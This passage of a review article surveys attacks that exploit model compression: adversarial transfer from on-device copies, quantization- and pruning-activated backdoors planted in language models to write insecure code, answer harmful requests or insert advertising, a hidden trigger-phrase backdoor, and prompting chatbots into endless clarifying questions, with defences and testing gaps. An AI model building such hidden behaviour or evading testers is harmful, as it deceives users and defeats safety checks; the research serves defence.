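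The test shows that having the model file is not always enough for a successful attack, but it does not show that Google's design is safe. An attacker cannot compute gradients from the on-device model's file format, so Hong and colleagues had to approximate them. Google's server also returned only the predicted label, without confidence scores, and accepted only whole-number pixel values, so rounding could erase small changes to the picture. A more skilled attacker might rebuild the copy exactly and do better.

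### Making the copy less similar

The obvious solution is to train the on-device model separately, on different data and with a different design. Hong and colleagues regard this as perfect but uninteresting, because the provider would have to maintain two training systems and the small model would probably be less accurate. Their alternative, similarity-unpairing, fine-tunes the copy to minimize

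L(f′(x), y) + λ · cos(∇L(f(x), y), ∇L(f′(x), y)),

where f is the server model, f′ is the copy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The first term keeps the copy accurate, and the second pushes its gradients away from the server model's. The provider leaves the server model unchanged.

On a full-size copy of the CIFAR-10 model, 20 passes of this training raised the average number of queries from 29 to 3,412 and cut the attacker's success rate from 100% to 15%, with the model's accuracy at 91%. But when the second term was ten times as strong, accuracy fell to 72% and the attacker succeeded 97% of the time.

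A full-size copy is also too big for the devices in question. The abstract and the introduction give different figures for the overall benefit, so the measured results for compressed copies are a better guide. These are the best ones for quantization and pruning; ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories:

| Copy | Queries, undefended | Queries, defended | Attacker's success, defended |
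|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 1,132 | 74% |
| Pruned, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 881 | 81% |
| Quantized, ImageNet | 13 | 240 | 97% |
| Pruned, ImageNet | 12 | 148 | 99% |

On CIFAR-10, the defended copies kept their accuracy and helped an attacker about as little as a separately trained ResNet50 did, which was the goal. On ImageNet, the defence slowed attacks but didn't prevent many of them. A separately trained model remained safer to publish there, since an attacker using one needed 650 queries and succeeded 87% of the time. Hong and colleagues suggest that longer or more aggressive fine-tuning would close the gap, but after 25 passes an attacker using the defended copy still needed only about 170 queries.

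Quantizing first and fine-tuning afterwards worked best. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 model first and then quantizing it reduced its accuracy to 68%, and doing both at once reduced it to 47%.

Hong and colleagues advise providers to treat any server model as insecure if a compressed version is already public. This advice fits Amazon's service, but their own results for separately trained copies, and perhaps for Google's service, suggest that it is too broad. They leave open whether someone could design an attack to defeat similarity-unpairing. They also did not test the effect of publishing a series of updates, each of which would give attackers another copy to work from.

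## Large language models: where the argument has been tested since 2024

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have billions of parameters, so people usually have to quantize them to run them on their own computers. Hong has co-authored several papers on language models and on models that combine text with images, though not all of them concern an efficiency technique. A group at ETH Zurich has run the most direct tests of whether compression can bring out harmful behaviour hidden in a language model.

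### Hong's own papers

Slyman, Kanneganti and colleagues (2024), in *You Never Know*, asked whether quantization makes a model less fair when nobody has tampered with it. Earlier studies of image-only and text-only models had mostly found that compression amplifies social biases. The team, which included Hong, studied CLIP, a model that judges how well a caption fits a picture. They quantized eight versions of CLIP using three methods, two at 8 bits and one at 4. Before and after quantization, they measured how much each version's ability to recognize people varied with gender, age or skin tone, and whether its image searches favoured one group.

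Individual models were biased, but quantization did not shift their bias in any consistent direction. Three of the paper's 66 statistical tests were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce. With only eight models, though, the tests could easily have missed a real effect. For one gender measure under PyTorch's 8-bit method, the plausible change ranged from 2 percentage points in one direction to 20 in the other. An engineer therefore can't predict from these results how quantization will affect a particular model's bias.

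Hong also co-wrote *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025), which found that 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a language model withstood random memory errors better than the unquantized version, much as the low-precision digit classifiers had in 2019.

The third paper, *Asking Forever* (2026), returns to attacks that waste the owner's computing power. The attacker alters a chatbot so that it keeps asking clarifying questions and puts off the answer. Each reply looks harmless, but the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so the total amount it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. Coalson, Fang and Hong tested four models with 3 to 22 billion parameters on 500 questions, with another language model playing the user. Altering the internal calculations while the models ran raised the number of turns 8.6-fold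 on average and the amount of text they read 88-fold. If generating text costs five times as much as reading it, the average conversation became 9.6 times as expensive.

These figures depend heavily on the simulation. The test capped conversations at ten turns, and an unaltered model needed about one, so the largest increase, 9.9-fold, is close to the maximum the test could record. The simulated user also answered every question, while many real people would give up. Coalson and colleagues say they measured the model's tendency to prolong a conversation and did not try to predict whether users would respond. A supplier could also train this tendency into the model permanently, but an owner would soon notice, because the two models altered this way gave a usable answer to at most four of 250 arithmetic problems.

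Telling the model to answer directly did not help against either version of the attack. Showing it five examples of direct answers cut the number of turns by 17% to 24%, but made the model read 58 times as much text in an ordinary conversation.

The attack exploits models' tendency to ask for clarification, which developers encourage, and does not need early exits, quantization or pruning. The paper cites DeepSloth, which has the same aim, as a forerunner. But if an attacker can raise the cost of running a model that has no efficiency technique, such attacks are not unique to efficient models.

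Hong also builds efficient systems. *Harnessing Input-Adaptive Inference for Efficient VLN* (Kang, Perincherry and colleagues, 2025) studies simulated robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "Go into the bathroom." Adding an existing early-exit method cut computation per step by a third, but the robots misread their surroundings and travelled about 50% farther. As a result, total computation fell by only 7%, and the share of successful trips dropped from 66% to 44%. The team's own method ignores views far from any possible path, exits early on less important remaining views and reuses earlier results for familiar scenes. It saved up to 60% of the computation but reduced success by 11.7% on average. Under disturbances such as changed lighting, the efficient robots lost 7% to 10% more performance than the originals, so the savings made them somewhat more fragile even without an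 attacker.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* planted harmful behaviour in compressed image classifiers, but none of these four papers does the same in a compressed language model. Evidence on whether that part of Hong's argument applies to language models has to come from other people's experiments.

### Harm that appears after quantization

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) brought the quantization-activated attack to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. The attacker retrains an existing model and uploads the full-precision version to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. Users then download the model and quantize it themselves.

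The ETH Zurich group adapted a later method that trains the good and bad behaviour in separate stages, whereas Hong and colleagues had trained them together. They first train a model to behave badly, then restore its good behaviour at full precision without moving any parameter far enough to change the value it rounds to. If quantization rounds to the nearest 0.1, a parameter can move anywhere between 0.15 and 0.25 and still become 0.2. The quantized model therefore stays exactly as harmful as before.

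The attack worked on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and against three quantization methods at once. In one test, the group used StarCoder-3b, a model that writes computer code, and checked its output for four kinds of security flaw. At full precision, the tampered model wrote secure code 82.6% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the original, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the tampered one. After 8-bit quantization, its rate fell to 2.8%. The tasks were chosen to invite those four flaws, so these rates don't measure how secure the model's code is in general. In another test, the group made Phi-3, a model with safety training, mention McDonald's in 72% of its answers once it was quantized.

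Some models are easier to exploit than others. The largest parameter in each block sets the distance between rounding steps, so a model with more large parameters gives the attacker a wider range in which to adjust parameters. This range was almost twice as wide in Phi-2 as in StarCoder-1b, and the gap in code security between the full-precision and quantized versions reached 80 points in Phi-2, compared with 56 in StarCoder-1b. Egashira and colleagues suggest that developers could make models harder to exploit by keeping parameters small during training.

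They also tried adding random noise to the parameters before quantizing, a defense that had mostly failed against Hong's attacks on image models. With the right amount of noise, Phi-2's rate of secure code at 8 bits rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, and its coding ability stayed intact. A tenth of that amount raised the rate only to 33%, and ten times as much ruined the model.

The 2024 attack requires the attacker to know exactly how each parameter will round. That is impossible for the most popular formats in GGUF, a type of file that people use to run language models on their own computers. These formats set the rounding steps for a whole block of parameters together, so changing one parameter can affect how the others round. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found in *Mind the Gap* that an estimate is enough. They let each parameter move only towards its rounded value, which usually leaves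 the rounding unchanged.

They attacked two Qwen2.5 models and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in nine GGUF formats of 2 to 6 bits. A single tampered Llama wrote secure code almost 100% of the time at full precision, but only 11% to 44% of the time in the nine formats. The original Llama wrote secure code 71.5% of the time. Making the model refuse ordinary requests was harder, and it refused only 21% to 32% of them. The attack carried over only partly to two other quantization methods. A Qwen model wrote insecure code much more often under both, but a planted advertising word appeared in barely 1% of its answers, compared with 40% under GGUF.

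Unlike in the 2024 threat model, the person who triggers the attack may be an honest volunteer, and the victims may never have seen the full-precision model. This is because converting a model to GGUF takes more computation, so volunteers often do it and upload the result for others.

Noise worked against this attack too, but Llama needed only a tenth as much as Qwen2.5-3b, and the larger amount began to damage Llama. Egashira and colleagues had to find the right level for each model by experiment. As a rough rule, their results suggest adding as much noise as possible without lowering the model's ordinary test scores, which would have been enough on Phi-2 and both of these models. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) keeps the same threat model and still adds the harm first, then removes it at full precision, but uses a different training objective.

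### Harm that appears after pruning

Pruning gives attackers a similar opportunity because they can easily predict which parameters a user's software will remove. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, put harmful behaviour into parameters that pruning was likely to keep and the correction for it into parameters that pruning was likely to remove. Pruning the model then removes the correction but leaves the harmful behaviour in place.

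They tested five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, against the three pruning methods in vLLM, a popular program for running language models. The attacker did not know which method the user would choose or how much of the model it would remove. One test counted how many of 300 harmful requests a model answered. These are the percentages for Wanda, one of the three methods, along with those for honest models pruned in the same way:

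| Model | Unpruned | 20% removed | 50% removed | 2 of every 4 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, honest | 7.7 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tampered | 9.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| Llama3.1-8B, honest | 7.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, tampered | 2.0 | 93.3 | 92.3 | 63.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, honest | 3.0 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B, tampered | 3.0 | 91.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 |

The paper's introduction reports success rates above 90% for all three pruning methods, but these are the highest rates for each method. With SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining parameters to make up for the ones it removes, the tampered Llama answered at most 36% of the harmful requests. In one setting it answered 19.3%, hardly more than the untampered model's 18.7%.

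SparseGPT and Wanda both run sample text through a model to decide which weights to remove. When the sample consisted of harmful requests and refusals, SparseGPT produced models that answered fewer than 4% of harmful requests, although their scores on ordinary tests fell by 3 to 4 points. The same sample did not help with Wanda. Training a pruned Qwen model on a mixture of ordinary answers and refusals removed the harmful behavior after only five small updates, while ordinary training alone did not. These remedies work for a user who already suspects the model will answer harmful requests. A user worried about insecure code or hidden advertising would need different examples.

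### One model for many kinds of change

Each earlier attack targeted one technique, and it was unclear whether an attacker could combine them. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave well as released but badly after any of 13 changes that a user might make. These were five quantization methods, five pruning methods and three ways of merging the model with another to combine their abilities. During training, the researchers imitated each kind of change with an approximation that took little compute, such as random noise for quantization.

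The group tested four models, each with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three kinds of harm. The attack succeeded at least 20% of the time, a modest threshold, in 137 of the 156 combinations. The results varied widely. Llama 3.1 answered 6% of harmful requests before any change, 11% in a GGUF format, 76% after another kind of 4-bit quantization and 98% after one kind of merging.

Light compression often failed to trigger the harm. In a test with a planted advertising word, Llama used the word in 3% of its answers after one method of 8-bit quantization, and in 2% after Wanda had removed a tenth of the parameters. With the same quantization method at 4 bits, the word appeared in 16% or 95% of answers, depending on which sample text the user had given the software. In two of the three scenarios, the tampered Llama performed about 9% worse on ordinary tests even before compression, which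 a careful comparison with the original might reveal.

The attack also worked after changes the group had not trained it for. The group tried six more compression methods, and five triggered the planted word in at least 96% of answers. In a preliminary experiment, even harmless further training could set off the attack. Merging and further training do not make a model more efficient, so these results weaken the case against efficiency techniques in particular. They suggest that the vulnerability comes from changing a model after someone has checked it, whatever the reason for the change. Quantization and pruning matter because they are among the most common changes of this kind.

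The method also casts doubt on the noise defence. A model trained to misbehave when random noise is added to its parameters might do so when a user adds noise to protect against tampering. This is only a prediction, because the main experiments in *All-in-One* do not include a defence.

### Honest models after compression

The main results on quantization from 2024 and 2025 don't show whether compression makes an untampered model less safe, because they compare the tampered models only with an original at full precision.

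The pruning study does include honest models, in the table above. Removing a fifth of the parameters barely changed the share of harmful requests they answered, and two of the three answered slightly fewer. Removing half roughly doubled or tripled the share for Qwen and Llama but made little difference for OLMo. Removing two of every four neighbouring parameters, a pattern that some hardware can process faster, had the clearest effect, and all three models then answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests. This pattern also removes half of the parameters, so the loss of safety depends on how a user prunes as well as how much.

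Heavy pruning alone can therefore make a model that nobody has tampered with less safe, although the effect is much smaller than that of a planted attack. This finding and the mixed results on bias in CLIP give engineers a reason to test a compressed model even when they trust its supplier, but they do not show that compression generally makes untampered models unsafe.

### Who tests the compressed version

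The planted attacks described here are researchers' demonstrations, but a real one could expose many people. According to *Mind the Gap*, by 2025 Hugging Face held more than 70,000 models in the GGUF formats that the paper attacked, and people had downloaded such models over 100 million times. These figures show how widely people use the formats but don't measure how many of the files are malicious.

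In 2024, Egashira and colleagues wrote that thorough testing of quantized models was "entirely absent" from popular sharing sites. They recommended that the sites test how uploaded models behave after quantization and that users do the same before relying on one. Testing should be fairly simple for GGUF, since the site already has the quantized file that people will run. Testing is harder when users compress models themselves, because a site cannot try every combination of method, setting and sample text. Each user has only one version to test, but probably has less time and expertise than the site.

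Even testing the compressed model can miss the harm. In one *All-in-One* experiment, the compressed model contained a backdoor that made it answer in Chinese when a request included a certain three-word phrase. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, Llama answered in Chinese 95% of the time with the phrase and never without it, so a tester who did not know the phrase would have seen a model that worked normally.
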